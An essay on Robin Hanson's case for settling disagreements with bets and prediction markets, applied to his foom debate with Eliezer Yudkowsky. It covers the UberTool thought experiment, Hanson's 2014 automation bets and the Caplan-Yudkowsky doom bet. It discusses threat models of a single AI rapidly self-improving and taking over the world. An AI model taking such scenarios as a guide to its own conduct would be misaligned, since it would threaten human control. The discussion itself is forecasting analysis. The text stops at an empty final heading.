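# Robin Hanson's case for settling the AI foom dispute with bets and prediction markets

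## Why Hanson thinks disagreements should be bet on

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 1990 that people who disagree about a matter of fact should bet on it, and that the public should treat the resulting odds as the current expert consensus. He has applied this to his own dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI. In 2008 they debated whether one machine could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, and Hanson has since offered public bets on what AI will do.

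Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky argued that one AI might improve its own design, use the better design to find further improvements, and end up far ahead of everyone else within hours or weeks. This scenario is nicknamed "foom". Hanson expects gradual progress across many firms, with no single project getting far ahead of the others. Both positions are forecasts, so the dispute seems well suited to a bet.

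A bet here is an agreement between two people that one will pay the other, depending on how a stated question turns out. It needs a resolution criterion, which is an observable test that both people accept in advance for deciding who has won.

### From stakes to prices

Hanson had the idea in the autumn of 1988, according to his web page *Idea Futures* (1996), and later found that others had already published similar ones. He set it out in *Could Gambling Save Science?* (1990), a paper for a London conference on risk and gambling, written while he was a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute. He complained that academics are rewarded much more for telling a good story than for being right, because grants, publications and tenure depend on what other insiders think today. Alfred Wegener, for example, published his theory of continental drift in 1915, but his contemporaries thought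 it impossible. He died an intellectual outcast in 1930, some three decades before geologists accepted the theory. Hanson suspects that some of Wegener's peers found it plausible but kept quiet to protect their careers, which would have made experts' statements a poor guide to their beliefs.

People can assert a claim about as easily whether or not they believe it. But someone who doubts his claim expects to lose a bet on it more often, and so to lose more money on average. A willingness to bet is therefore better evidence of belief than a confident tone. Hanson found a precedent from around 1651, when chemical physicians whom the British medical schools had shut out issued a challenge. The two sides would divide 200 or 500 poor patients by lot, each treat half, and count the funerals. The loser would forfeit 300 florins.

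The arithmetic is short. Suppose someone risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b*, and puts the chance of winning at *p*. On average she wins *pb* and loses (1 − *p*)*a*, so she comes out ahead when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*a*, which rearranges to

*p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Hanson imagines Wegener offering a token bet on his theory at 1-4 odds. If Wegener risks $10 to win $40, his break-even probability is the amount he risks divided by the total stakes, 10/50, or 20%. If he thinks continental drift has a 30% chance of being right, he expects to gain 0.3 × $40 − 0.7 × $10 = $5. A geologist who gives the theory a 1% chance can take the other side, risking $40 to win $10, and expects to gain 0.99 × $10 − 0.01 × $40 = $9.50. Both can expect a profit only because they disagree about how likely the theory is.

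An accepted bet shows only a bound on each person's belief. Here, an onlooker learns that Wegener thinks the chance is at least 20% and the geologist thinks it is at most 20%. Refusals matter too, because a geologist who calls the theory impossible but turns down an expected gain of $9.50 would need to explain why. Hanson cared about this because Wegener's opponents could no longer dismiss him with silence or ridicule. They would have to accept his 20%, with what it implied about the importance of his research, or put up money to push the odds down.

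Pushing the odds down requires a market. In Hanson's design a bank sells, for $10, a pair of coupons reading "$10 if rain Monday" and "$10 if not rain Monday". Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank runs no risk, and the buyer can sell whichever coupon she doesn't want. If the rain coupon trades at $3.20, the market is putting the chance of rain at 32%. Anyone who thinks the true chance is 50% values the coupon at $5 and buys, which raises the price, while anyone who thinks it is 20% sells. A prediction market is a market in contracts of this kind, which pay out if a stated event happens, so that people can read the price as a probability. The price is what outsiders get from the arrangement. A journalist can print it and an official can act on it, and neither has to judge the underlying quarrel. (Futarchy, Hanson's later scheme for letting such markets choose government policies, grew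 from the same root.)

Hanson also wanted betting markets to fund research. In one of his hypothetical examples, a foundation spends millions subsidizing a market on the mass of the neutrino. A laboratory spends about $300,000 over three years on a measurement and finds at most a 0.1% chance that the mass exceeds a certain threshold, while the market price implies 4%. It quietly bets against the high mass, publishes, persuades others in the field, and sells out after the price has fallen to 0.7%, having made $400,000. Nobody has to decide in advance who is qualified to do the work. The example depends on the subsidy, though, and a reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, later doubted that anyone would subsidize markets on general questions heavily enough to make them work.

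In a 2013 post titled *Bets Argue*, Hanson returned to the simpler case of a bet between two people. Defending the post in the comments, he pointed out that people don't profit from arguing either. They spend time and effort on it to persuade others, and he suggested betting for the same reason. A bet should persuade, he wrote, because "all else equal believing more makes you willing to bet more."

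One commenter thought this was self-defeating because, if everybody knows that people bet in order to persuade, people will bet regardless of what they believe, and the bets will persuade no one. But the wish to persuade only weakens the signal. On an even $100 bet, someone who gives herself an 80% chance of winning expects to gain $60, and someone who privately gives himself 20% expects to lose $60. Both may want to impress the audience, but the second has to value that $120 more than the first does for the bet to be equally worthwhile.

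### Whose tax on bullshit?

Alex Tabarrok, another George Mason economist, coined the best-known slogan for this view in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes with his colleague Tyler Cowen. Nate Silver, whose statistical model gave Barack Obama a high chance of winning a second term, had offered one of his critics a bet on the election, and the public editor of the *New York Times*, which carried Silver's blog, had called the offer inappropriate.

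She worried that a bet would make Silver look like a partisan. Tabarrok answered that a forecaster who believes his own odds should be happy to take either side. At the time, Silver's model implied odds of between 3 and 4 to 1 on Obama. At 3 to 1, a bet on Obama risks $300 to win $100, and a bet on Mitt Romney risks $100 to win $300. Someone who sincerely gives Obama a 75% chance expects to break even on either bet, so a coin toss could pick his side. Tabarrok suggested that it would be even better for the *Times* to bet part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side and tell him which one after the election.

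It is easy to see why people attribute Tabarrok's line to Hanson. The economist Art Carden (2013) credited it to Tabarrok in the same sentence in which he named Hanson among the people who had influenced him on betting. The line also relies on the same mechanism as Hanson's 1990 paper, since the stake costs an insincere speaker more. But Tabarrok was concerned with the honesty of individual pundits, whereas Hanson wanted a public price that would outlast any particular pundit.

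Tabarrok added in *Bets and Beliefs* (2013) that a tax on bullshit also reduces its supply, because people who might have to bet think harder and speak more precisely. He quoted the economist Adam Ozimek, who had noticed that bloggers often convey an attitude toward a position without making any particular claim, and that settling the terms of a bet forces them to make one. This may be the most robust of the benefits, since it doesn't depend on inferring what people believe from how much they stake.

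### Cowen and the tax on ideas

The main critic was Cowen, and the argument began in March 2009 over a bet that Greg Mankiw had offered Paul Krugman on the Obama administration's growth forecast. Krugman had not taken it up. The economist Barkley Rosser, commenting under a post by Bryan Caplan (2009), thought Krugman was right to ignore it, because the real disagreement was about whether the fiscal stimulus would work, and it could work even if growth fell a little short of an optimistic forecast. Another commenter replied that haggling over the measure is part of the process and shows exactly where two people differ. Both have a point, but a bet on the wrong measure can produce a winner without settling the dispute.

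Cowen set the particular case aside and wrote in *Must you bet your views?* (2009) that a duty to bet would become "a tax upon ideas", and that people's investment portfolios are their real bets. In a follow-up post (2009), he added that nobody bets on more than a small share of their views, so never betting is acceptable.

Caplan, also an economist at George Mason, credits Hanson (2016) with curing him of a prejudice against betting, and he now advocates it much more fiercely than Hanson does. In his reply to Cowen, he first called betting a tax on false ideas, then said it was also a tax on thinking out loud, and finally narrowed this to a tax on people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. Hanson had drawn nearly the same line in the 1990 paper, where he hoped to separate "Here is an interesting idea to think about" from "This is the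 way it is, why won't you agree?" and to demand a stake only for the second.

That is a good rule if challengers respect it, but they may not. A commenter on a later Overcoming Bias post described someone who suggests a half-formed idea, is told "if you really believe that make a bet", and loses face by declining. Eli Dourado, who agreed with Tabarrok on most points, conceded in *Some points on betting* (2013) that a betting norm probably frightens people into repeating conventional views.

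Cowen's claim that portfolios reveal beliefs is weaker. Caplan pointed out that an index fund bundles together bets on economic policy, the resilience of the economy and much else, and only on how they affect stock prices. Tabarrok made the general point that the world can turn out in many more ways than there are assets to buy. In *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* (2013), Caplan wrote that if portfolios revealed beliefs, Cowen could tell from a stranger's holdings what the stranger thinks about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. Cowen also repeatedly asks why anyone with such foresight doesn't run a successful hedge fund. Caplan (2021) replied that he may be right that unemployment will fall to 4%, but if stock prices already reflect this, he has nothing to gain from buying stocks. He could still gain by betting against someone who disagrees.

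Cowen made a better argument in a 2013 post. He wrote that people leave their portfolios alone for years because a wide range of portfolios suits them about equally well. A small bet keeps them inside that range, so it doesn't sacrifice anything they care about. They bet to express themselves, much as a fan cheers for a basketball team. In 2010, a reader had made a cruder version of this argument to Caplan, saying he would believe in the bettors' conviction when they staked $25,000. Caplan answered that if a few hundred dollars were nothing to academics, he would easily find people to bet with, but in practice "it's like pulling teeth."

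Pride, then, is probably holding those academics back, and Cowen himself named it as the real reward of small bets. This is compatible with Hanson's argument, which requires people to lose something when they are wrong, because embarrassment is a loss. But it makes the break-even formula less useful. If a bettor stands to lose $100 and a good deal of face, *a* is no longer $100, and nobody can work out what she believes from the published odds.

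Cowen also observed that science, journalism and business had done very well without small personal bets, and accused the bettors of wanting to see other people get their comeuppance. In *Suspecting Truth-Hiders* (2013), Hanson granted that existing institutions deserve some deference. But he argued that we should be suspicious of professions that avoid incentives for accuracy, just as an inspector would suspect a private motive if a restaurant hid part of its kitchen. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence that a profession with more betting would get more things right.

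### Bets that work as insurance

The economist Noah Smith agreed with Caplan that macroeconomists project more certainty than they have, but argued in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) that a bet doesn't necessarily show what the bettor believes. A bet is an asset, and its risk depends on how it combines with everything else the person owns. If a homeowner pays $1,000 for a policy that pays $200,000 if her house burns down, her break-even probability is 0.5%. She may think the true chance is 0.2% and buy the policy anyway, so her purchase doesn't show that she expects a fire. In a LessWrong discussion of Smith's post, readers recalled that Stephen Hawking bet against the existence of black holes so that he would have some consolation if his life's work turned out to be about something that didn't exist.

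Smith also demonstrated that a bet need not reveal what the bettor thinks. He made bets with two people, each of whom thought him an idiot for offering, and arranged the pair so that he could not lose overall. Tabarrok replied that this is rare, because most personal bets create an asset that exists nowhere else and that nobody can offset. Caplan replied that ordinary people think about questions separately, so when they bet on inflation they think about inflation and forget their mortgage.

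That seems right for bets over lunch, but it is less reassuring for large events that would change the bettor's own life. In his 1990 paper, for example, Hanson suggests that a company founded to exploit cold fusion could bet against cold fusion as insurance, so that it risked its money only on its own skill as a developer. This is a sensible use of a market, but an onlooker who took the bet as the company's opinion would conclude the opposite of what the company believes. Market prices need not remove this problem either. One of the LessWrong commenters pointed out that whole markets hedge, and that an asset that pays off in bad times costs more than its expected return would justify.

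Hanson accepted in 1990 that odds would reflect people's attitudes to risk and existing stakes as well as their beliefs. He expected the distortion to be minor unless those attitudes and stakes correlated with beliefs and the bets approached people's total wealth. He also listed an exception, which was that few people would bet that technology will soon make everyone too rich to care about money, or that nuclear war will destroy most of civilization, even if they believed it. Both cases are related to the payoff problem, which is that anyone who bets on catastrophe cannot collect or spend the winnings.

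### Confidence and being right

Two commenters on *Bets Argue* questioned why a bet should matter to anyone else, even if it reveals what the bettor believes. One imagined needing an electronic circuit. One person sketches a design and bets that it works, while another submits a competent analysis. The bet shows the designer's confidence, but a stranger's confidence is little evidence that the circuit will work. If the designer were famous for rarely making mistakes, his opinion would be worth having, but then he would have no need to bet. The other commenter asked what could show stronger belief than a suicide bomber.

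Hanson replied only that it is reasonable to shift your view somewhat when someone else pays a cost to show theirs. Caplan goes further, relying on betting records rather than single bets. In a 2017 post, he wrote that one win may be luck, but that he had won 14 out of 14 bets, and he compared a record like that to a tennis ranking. By January 2021 he expected to reach 22 out of 22.

A commenter there, Dylan, who said he had learned this at a hedge fund, pointed out that Caplan mostly backs the status quo and finds people who will bet against it at even odds. Such bets steadily win small sums, but one loss can wipe out the gains. Someone who takes only bets with a 95% chance of success will win 22 in a row about a third of the time, even without any insight into which upheaval is the real one. Caplan's record shows that many people who predict upheaval are overconfident, but it is much weaker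 evidence about any particular upheaval, and foom would be an extreme one.

The complaint that betting encourages conformity also depends on even odds. An even bet is only worth taking if you think you have more than a 50% chance of winning, so someone who gives an unpopular theory a 10% chance can refuse to bet on it in good faith. Yet a 10% chance of something important may be worth defending. The commenter who raised this on Overcoming Bias thought that pressure to accept bets would therefore penalize people who defend improbable ideas. He or she allowed that prediction markets do less harm, because they pay more to people who bet against the majority and turn out to be right. Hanson had Wegener bet at 1-4 odds for this reason.

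Long odds can compensate someone for the financial risk of betting against the conventional view, but not for the risk to her reputation. Another reader of the blog observed that if she loses, she looks like a crank, whereas someone who loses a bet on the conventional view was wrong alongside respectable people.

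## The foom debate and Hanson's own bet offers

Hanson began the debate on November 12, 2008, by asking readers of Overcoming Bias to imagine that they were venture capitalists who had received a business plan from a company called UberTool. His post, "Fund UberTool?", is now the first chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects the exchange.

### Would you fund UberTool?

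Tools sometimes help people improve those same tools, as when computers help engineers design faster computers. Hanson thought that a set of tools could occasionally improve very quickly in this way, and he called this a storm of mutual improvement. Most storms end soon, and by his count no more than three in human history had lasted long enough to change the world economy's growth rate much.

UberTool thinks it has found the tools for another one, and its plan is roughly foom with a company in place of the AI. It plans to spend millions on improving the tools and to keep the main improvements to itself, using them to make its own developers more productive. It doesn't plan to stop until its costs are low enough to let it enter and dominate most industries, and so "take over the world".

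Hanson granted that, with such a large prize, even a tiny chance of success might tempt an investor. Suppose a $10 million stake would be worth $10 trillion if the plan worked. To break even, the investor would need only about a one-in-a-million chance of success. Hanson asked what it would take to convince anyone that UberTool had even a tiny chance. The investor would also worry that a company more powerful than any government could ignore its shareholders.

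Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the innovation would have to be on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, though he thought farming set the standard too low. If something looked much larger than farming, he saw no reason for its impact to be smaller. But he would be highly skeptical of an UberTool company that talked about return on investment and discounted future cash flows, meaning what its future profits are worth today. He would suspect that the company wasn't acting as people would if they really believed in their tools.

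This fits poorly with Hanson's view that money reveals belief. A founder who expects to dominate most industries has little reason to calculate a rate of return, and may have just as little interest in winning a bet. Yudkowsky was writing about a company's sales pitch, and he didn't say that believers should refuse to bet. But if he was right about the pitch, some of the usual signs of financial seriousness would count against a company that claimed to be close to foom.

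### What odds did Engelbart deserve?

The next day Hanson discussed a real case, that of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart had proposed that people use computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. His team built a working hypertext system, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. He had understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and he had skilled people using their own tools to improve those tools. Hanson asked what odds it would have been reasonable to give Engelbart's team of taking over the world, though Engelbart himself never suggested that it might.

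On November 15, Hanson wrote that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and that his team dispersed without coming close to displacing much of anything. He doubted it would have made much difference if Engelbart had traveled in time to see a demonstration of modern tools. Most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. If so, a team that keeps its work secret gives up most of the progress it needs. Hanson then asked why the scenario should seem reasonable for an AI if it isn't reasonable for UberTool.

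Engelbart's one failure doesn't narrow the odds much, because even if teams like his had a 5% chance, 19 out of 20 would fail. Yudkowsky, commenting on a November 16 post, also named several factors he thought explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. One was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. A better mouse does little for the brain of the person designing the next mouse, whereas an AI that improved its own design would be improving the designer. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would build on their earlier gains any more than human teams with tools do.

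That looks like a crux, and they might have bet on it if they had agreed on how to measure it. But in these opening posts, neither man gave odds for Engelbart or UberTool or offered the other a bet.

### A vote at a trading firm

In June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at a private event at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. According to Hanson's report, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011), the audience favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterward.

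Hanson rightly put the word "won" in quotation marks. He finished with seven fewer votes than he started with, and came out ahead only because Yudkowsky lost thirteen. The margin moved by six votes, while the total fell by twenty. If those twenty people had voted and split 11 to 9 for Yudkowsky, he would have won by one vote.

Some of the audience may have gone home. One commenter reported that, according to the recording, the number of undecided people had risen. If so, the debate mostly made people less sure, which may be reasonable after ninety minutes on a subject that took another commenter at least twenty hours to read up on. Hanson also thought his win showed little about him, since contrarians usually win such debates. A commenter suggested that they win because most of the audience has never heard their arguments before.

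Even with full attendance, the vote would have been a crude measure, because a listener whose confidence in the motion fell from 95% to 55% would have voted the same way both times. Jane Street's traders price uncertain events for a living, and averaging their probabilities before and after the debate would have been much more informative.

The motion was also too vague to bet on. One commenter thought the only real question was how much counts as "much", and that the motion was obviously true already because Google and Facebook controlled far more of the world than the pioneers of farming or industry had. Another objected that Google wasn't founded at the beginning of an intelligence explosion, so the two could have watched the next thirty years unfold and still disagreed about who had won.

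### Twenty to one against a hardware boom

By 2014 Hanson was offering to bet money. Many people were predicting that computers would soon take over far more jobs, and Elon Musk had just warned of something seriously dangerous within five to ten years. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson (2014) looked for a consequence that would show up in official statistics. If software could soon do many more jobs, demand for it should rise greatly, and so should purchases of the hardware it runs on.

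The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) tracks computer and electronics hardware's share of the economy. Hanson gave the share as 2.3% in 1997, 1.7% in 2003, 1.58% in 2008 and 1.56% in 2012. He offered 20-1 odds that it would not rise above 5% by 2025. Someone who took the other side would risk $1 to win $20, so she would break even on average if the chance of the share rising above 5% was 1/21, or about 4.8%. Hanson made several other offers in the same post.

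| What would have to happen by 2025 for Hanson to lose | Most recent level he gave | Odds he gave | Taker's break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and electronics hardware above 5% of the US economy | 1.56% | 20-1 | 4.8% |
| Labor's share of US income below 40% | 58% | 12-1 | 7.7% |
| More than 200,000 US computer science majors | 43,000 | 10-1 | 9.1% |
| Computer science and engineering above 15% of US college majors | 7.9% | 8-1 | 11.1% |

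Hanson won the hardware bet easily. FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, has a *Gross Domestic Product* series for this industry that republishes the BEA's figures for value added, which is the value of the industry's output minus what it buys from other industries. Value added was $195 billion in 1997, when US GDP was about $8.6 trillion, which gives Hanson's 2.3%. By 2024 it had reached $299.8 billion. FRED's *Gross domestic product excluding final sales of computers* puts the rest of the economy at $29.15 trillion that year, so the share was about 1.0%. The industry would have had to be almost five times as large to reach 5%.

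It is unclear whether "by 2025" includes 2025, but the result is the same either way. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) reports real growth of 2.1% and price growth of 2.6% for 2025, which implies a GDP of around $30.5 trillion and a threshold of about $1.5 trillion. All US durable goods manufacturing, including cars, aircraft, machinery and steel, averaged $1.56 trillion over the year, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series for that sector. For Hanson to lose, computer and electronics makers would have had to account for nearly all of that.

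### Did he pick the wrong number?

Hanson's reasoning was about how much hardware people buy, but the statistic he chose measures what American industry produces. If a data center in Virginia buys a server from a factory in Taiwan, the purchase fits Hanson's argument but doesn't increase the value added of American manufacturers. The AI data-center boom could therefore be very large and barely change the statistic.

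Figures for computers alone are consistent with this. FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* shows that final sales of computers added 0.01 percentage points to US growth in 2025, after subtracting 0.01 points in 2024. GDP calculations count an imported server as investment and then subtract it as an import, so heavy buying of computers can add little to growth.

The industry also covers an odd mixture of products. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists semiconductors, navigational and medical instruments, and magnetic and optical media among its branches. Falling hardware prices are a further problem, because a share of GDP measures spending rather than computing power. Between 1997 and 2012 Americans acquired vastly more computing power while the industry's share fell by about a third, so someone who correctly predicted another vast increase in computing power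 could still have lost the bet.

Hanson wrote that it would be better to bet on software demand directly and to use world statistics, but that these seemed hard to find. A worldwide count of hardware purchases would have been a fairer test of his argument. He wouldn't necessarily have lost the bet on that count, since 5% is a very high threshold. Reaching it in the United States alone would have required buyers to spend about $1.5 trillion on hardware in 2025.

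### A bet about automation

We can learn very little about foom from the result, even if we ignore the flaws in the measure. Hanson was betting against a broad wave of automation, in which firms across the economy would buy machines to replace workers. Foom would be sudden and local, and needn't start with a hardware boom. Yudkowsky said during the debate that a roughly human-level mind could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. Someone who agreed with him could have expected foom in 2024 and still expected the hardware share to be close to 1% the day before.

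If the share had passed 5%, the result might still have favored Hanson's side of the foom dispute. A decade in which thousands of companies bought hardware and AI spread gradually through the economy is much closer to the future he describes than to one project racing ahead in secret. He would have lost money because his opponent was right about timing, but the bet would not have settled whether a single AI can leave everyone else behind.

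The deadline also matters, because neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky claimed in the debate to know when machine intelligence would arrive. Both thought it would probably come this century, so little change by 2025 is about what either could have expected. That result does count against people who were confident in 2014 that automation would transform the economy within ten years, although some of them could fairly object to the choice of statistic.

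### No takers?

In 2014, Hanson wrote "So far, I have no takers" about a bet he had offered to people who expected rapid automation. This doesn't show that believers in fast takeoff won't bet in general, because he was describing one offer at one set of odds, and many of the people it was aimed at may never have thought about foom.

The remark was also soon out of date. On December 9, 2014, Hanson added that a Twitter user called harryh had accepted the 20-1 bet for $50, so Hanson stood to lose $1,000. Chris Hallquist had taken the bet on labor's share of income, risking $100 against Hanson's $1,200. Another Twitter user, Sam, then offered to take Hanson's side of the hardware bet at 30-1, for up to five people at $10 each. Yudkowsky has since bet on AI with other people.

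People's failure to accept the bet is limited evidence of what they believed. Someone who gave the hardware boom a 10% chance would have expected to gain 0.1 × $1,000 − 0.9 × $50 = $55 on harryh's terms. If she had seen the offer and turned it down, that would be some evidence that she didn't really believe her 10% estimate. But nobody knows how many such people read the post. Those who did had to trust a stranger to pay a decade later, and anyone who shared Musk's fears had to wonder whether the money would be any use to her if she won.

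The worry about collecting was justified, though it was Hanson who had the trouble. On January 1, 2025, he added a final note to the post, saying he had won the bet but Hallquist was "nowhere to be found." Hanson seems not to have used escrow, where a third party holds the money until the bet is over. He had trouble collecting his $100 even though both sides had understood the question and there had been no catastrophe that year.

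### Scoring the debate afterward

About fifteen years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* tried to work out whose predictions had been better. Its writer searched the roughly 700 pages of the collected debate for claims on which strong evidence had since come in, and judged which man's view would have left a believer less surprised by what happened.

Yudkowsky did better on two questions. Hanson had seen promise in Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering facts about the world by hand, while Yudkowsky had considered it nearly hopeless. Modern language models don't build on Cyc. Hanson had also thought it slightly more likely that emulations (detailed scans of human brains running on computers) would arrive before AI that people had programmed. Emulations look as distant now as they did in 2008, but the reviewer gave Yudkowsky only a little credit on this question because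 both men had been very uncertain about timing.

Hanson did better on questions closer to foom. Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to use such different designs that they would struggle to share what they had learned or use one another's improvements, which would help a leading project stay ahead. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they have in most technologies. They largely converged on neural networks, particularly the transformer, and an improvement to transformers can now help with speech, images and text.

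Yudkowsky also thought that better algorithms mattered much more than computing power, which is why he could imagine foom happening on a single machine in a basement. Hanson gave more credit to hardware and to large amounts of accumulated knowledge. According to the reviewer, the computing power behind machine learning projects doubled every six months between 2012 and 2020. That is an increase by a factor of about 65,000, and the reviewer thought this growth was nearly always key to the improvement in performance. It would be harder for an AI that needs so much hardware to grow overnight without anyone noticing.

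The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done "a little better", and said that different weights could make the result anything from a draw to a clear win for him. That seems fair, and these questions bear on takeoff speed far more directly than the hardware bet did. But Hanson and Yudkowsky had not agreed on the questions or how to judge them. The reviewer chose the claims, worded them and decided what counted as right.

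The question about sharing shows how much can depend on the wording. Yudkowsky had doubted that AIs would be able to trade what they had learned with one another. The reviewer acknowledged that AIs weren't yet doing this, because they weren't enough like independent agents, but still called Hanson the clear winner because human engineers were constantly moving such content between systems. That is a sensible reading of what the two men were arguing about, but someone judging a written bet on Yudkowsky's claim might have had to call it unresolved.

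Missing probabilities are a bigger obstacle. Yudkowsky wrote that he expected AI to be mostly about algorithms, but that he couldn't rule out a large agency running its project on huge amounts of hardware from the start. The hardware-driven progress of the following years counts little against him if he gave that possibility a 40% chance in 2008, but he was badly wrong if he gave it 2%. A bet would at least have bounded his probability, but the reviewer had to judge him without one.

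## Bets made with people who expect fast AI progress

The payoff problem is worst for someone who expects AI to kill everyone, because she can't collect on an ordinary bet even if she is right. Yudkowsky and Bryan Caplan found a partial solution in 2017.

### Paying the pessimist first

In January 2017, Caplan announced that he had sent Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't share human goals, has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Because Caplan paid in advance, Yudkowsky can use his winnings before the world ends if he is right.

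The break-even probability depends on how much it is worth to have money early. Let *r* be the yearly real interest rate (the rate after inflation) at which Yudkowsky would be equally happy with money now or in 2030 if the world were certain to survive. Then $100 now is worth $100 × (1 + *r*)¹³ in 2030. If the chance of doom is *d*, he expects to repay (1 − *d*) × $200, so he breaks even when

*d* = 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³/2.

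| Real interest rate | Value in 2030 of $100 paid in 2017 | Break-even chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 5% | $189 | 6% |
| 5.5% | about $200 | about 0% |

The same $100 can therefore imply a belief that the chance of doom is about 50% or close to zero. Caplan himself wrote that he saw the deal primarily as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since above that he could double his money without Yudkowsky.

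The economist Scott Sumner went further in the comments and compared the bet to his mortgage, which he also wouldn't have to repay if the world ended. He thought the bet made sense as a way for two prominent intellectuals to go on record, but that without the publicity it was just a loan.

Sumner's objection is stronger than it looks. Suppose Caplan could have bought a bond that paid 2% above inflation. If the world ends, he gets nothing from either the bond or Yudkowsky. If it survives, the bond pays him $129 and Yudkowsky pays him $200. As long as he trusts Yudkowsky to pay, the bet is better for him whether he puts the chance of doom at 1% or 90%. If a bank would lend to Yudkowsky at the same rate, he would owe it $129 instead of $200 if the world survived, so a bank loan would be a better way to bet on doom. If he could only borrow at 8%, Caplan's terms would be attractive even if he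 expected the world to survive. An observer therefore can't infer Yudkowsky's fears from the bet without knowing the rate at which he could borrow.

Paying first also requires Caplan to trust Yudkowsky. The money only helps Yudkowsky if he spends it before the world ends, and Caplan then depends on his future income and goodwill to be repaid. Putting the money in escrow until 2030 would protect Caplan, but Yudkowsky could not spend it before then. The commenter Ted Sanders thought the most important uncertainty was whether both men or their estates would remember to settle. At a 2% interest rate, a 35% chance of default on the bet would make the bond as good a deal for Caplan.

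Yudkowsky's reason for the bet was partly a joke. He explained in the comments that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one against Donald Trump winning the presidency and the other against AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beating the champion Lee Sedol. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky wanted him to bet on human survival. Yudkowsky stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about 2030, though he admitted people might draw conclusions from his saying that surviving until then seemed the most he could reasonably ask.

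The AlphaGo loss is a little awkward for someone who expects AI to advance in sudden jumps, since he bet against one. But a person can expect jumps without knowing which ones will come or when.

Caplan and Yudkowsky bet on whether humanity will survive, not on whether AI will foom. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so he would win even if one AI had overtaken the world in a week and spared us. Yudkowsky would win even if dozens of competing AIs had displaced humanity gradually over years.

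A commenter called entirelyuseless described a bet with Yudkowsky in which the commenter paid him $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds an unaligned superintelligence and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, the commenter breaks even at a 1% chance of that happening. The bet avoids the problem of collecting winnings after an apocalypse, because the prize is due only if the world survives. However, this bet doesn't depend on takeoff speed either.

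### The search for an early test

For a bet on takeoff speed to pay out in time to be useful, the two sides must disagree about how likely some early event is. Yudkowsky spent many hours in 2021 looking for such an event with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who thinks AI is dangerous but expects it to transform the economy over years.

They did find a clear disagreement. In a conversation that September, later published, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, asked Christiano and Yudkowsky how long the step from subhuman to superhuman AI might take, on a range from two hours to two years. Christiano basically ruled out two hours, because an AI that could foom in two hours would be preceded by one that could foom in two years. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but they disagreed about whether it would come more than two years earlier, giving it time to finish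 its foom before the faster one arrived.

Christiano guessed that the time an AI needs to foom might halve every year. Two years is 17,520 hours, so it would take about thirteen halvings to reach two hours. On his guess, the world would see a two-year foom more than a decade before a two-hour one was possible. But a foom can't be timed before it happens, so they needed something else to measure.

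Christiano offered to bet on almost anything in AI, science or technology, and let Yudkowsky pick. He suggested benchmark scores, investment, the revenue of particular products and the size of labs. He expected measurable trends to break less often than Yudkowsky did, so he thought the two of them should disagree about many ordinary numbers. He was also annoyed that Yudkowsky had repeatedly said reality surprises people who think like Christiano, and thought anyone who says this should be able to name a forecast on which they would do better.

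Yudkowsky's explanation was that two theories can disagree about the end and still agree about the years before it. In his scenario, business goes on as usual until the world abruptly starts to end, while in Christiano's, growth continues smoothly until it ends the world. Both men would therefore extrapolate the same straight lines for the next few years. In effect, each wanted the other to make predictions first. Yudkowsky asked Christiano to write down what he thought was bold and predictable about the next five years, so that Yudkowsky could object to anything he doubted.

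Yudkowsky is right that someone can be confident about a long-run outcome without being able to predict the next few years. An engineer might be confident that people would one day reach the Moon and have no idea what rockets would look like in five years. But if both theories imply the same probabilities for the next five years, nothing that happens in those years can support one over the other, and Yudkowsky can't count surprising AI advances in his favor. Christiano also said that if they really did agree about the near future, Yudkowsky shouldn't later claim that the world had turned out as he said.

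Economic growth looked like a more promising subject for a bet. Yudkowsky thought the world economy was much more likely to double within some four-year period before the world ended if Christiano was right than if he himself was. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a version with a lower threshold, giving a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. He recognized that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was visibly about to end, so he suggested paying Yudkowsky once the end looked close. The two of them would have to agree on when that was.

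### A gold medal and one bit of credit

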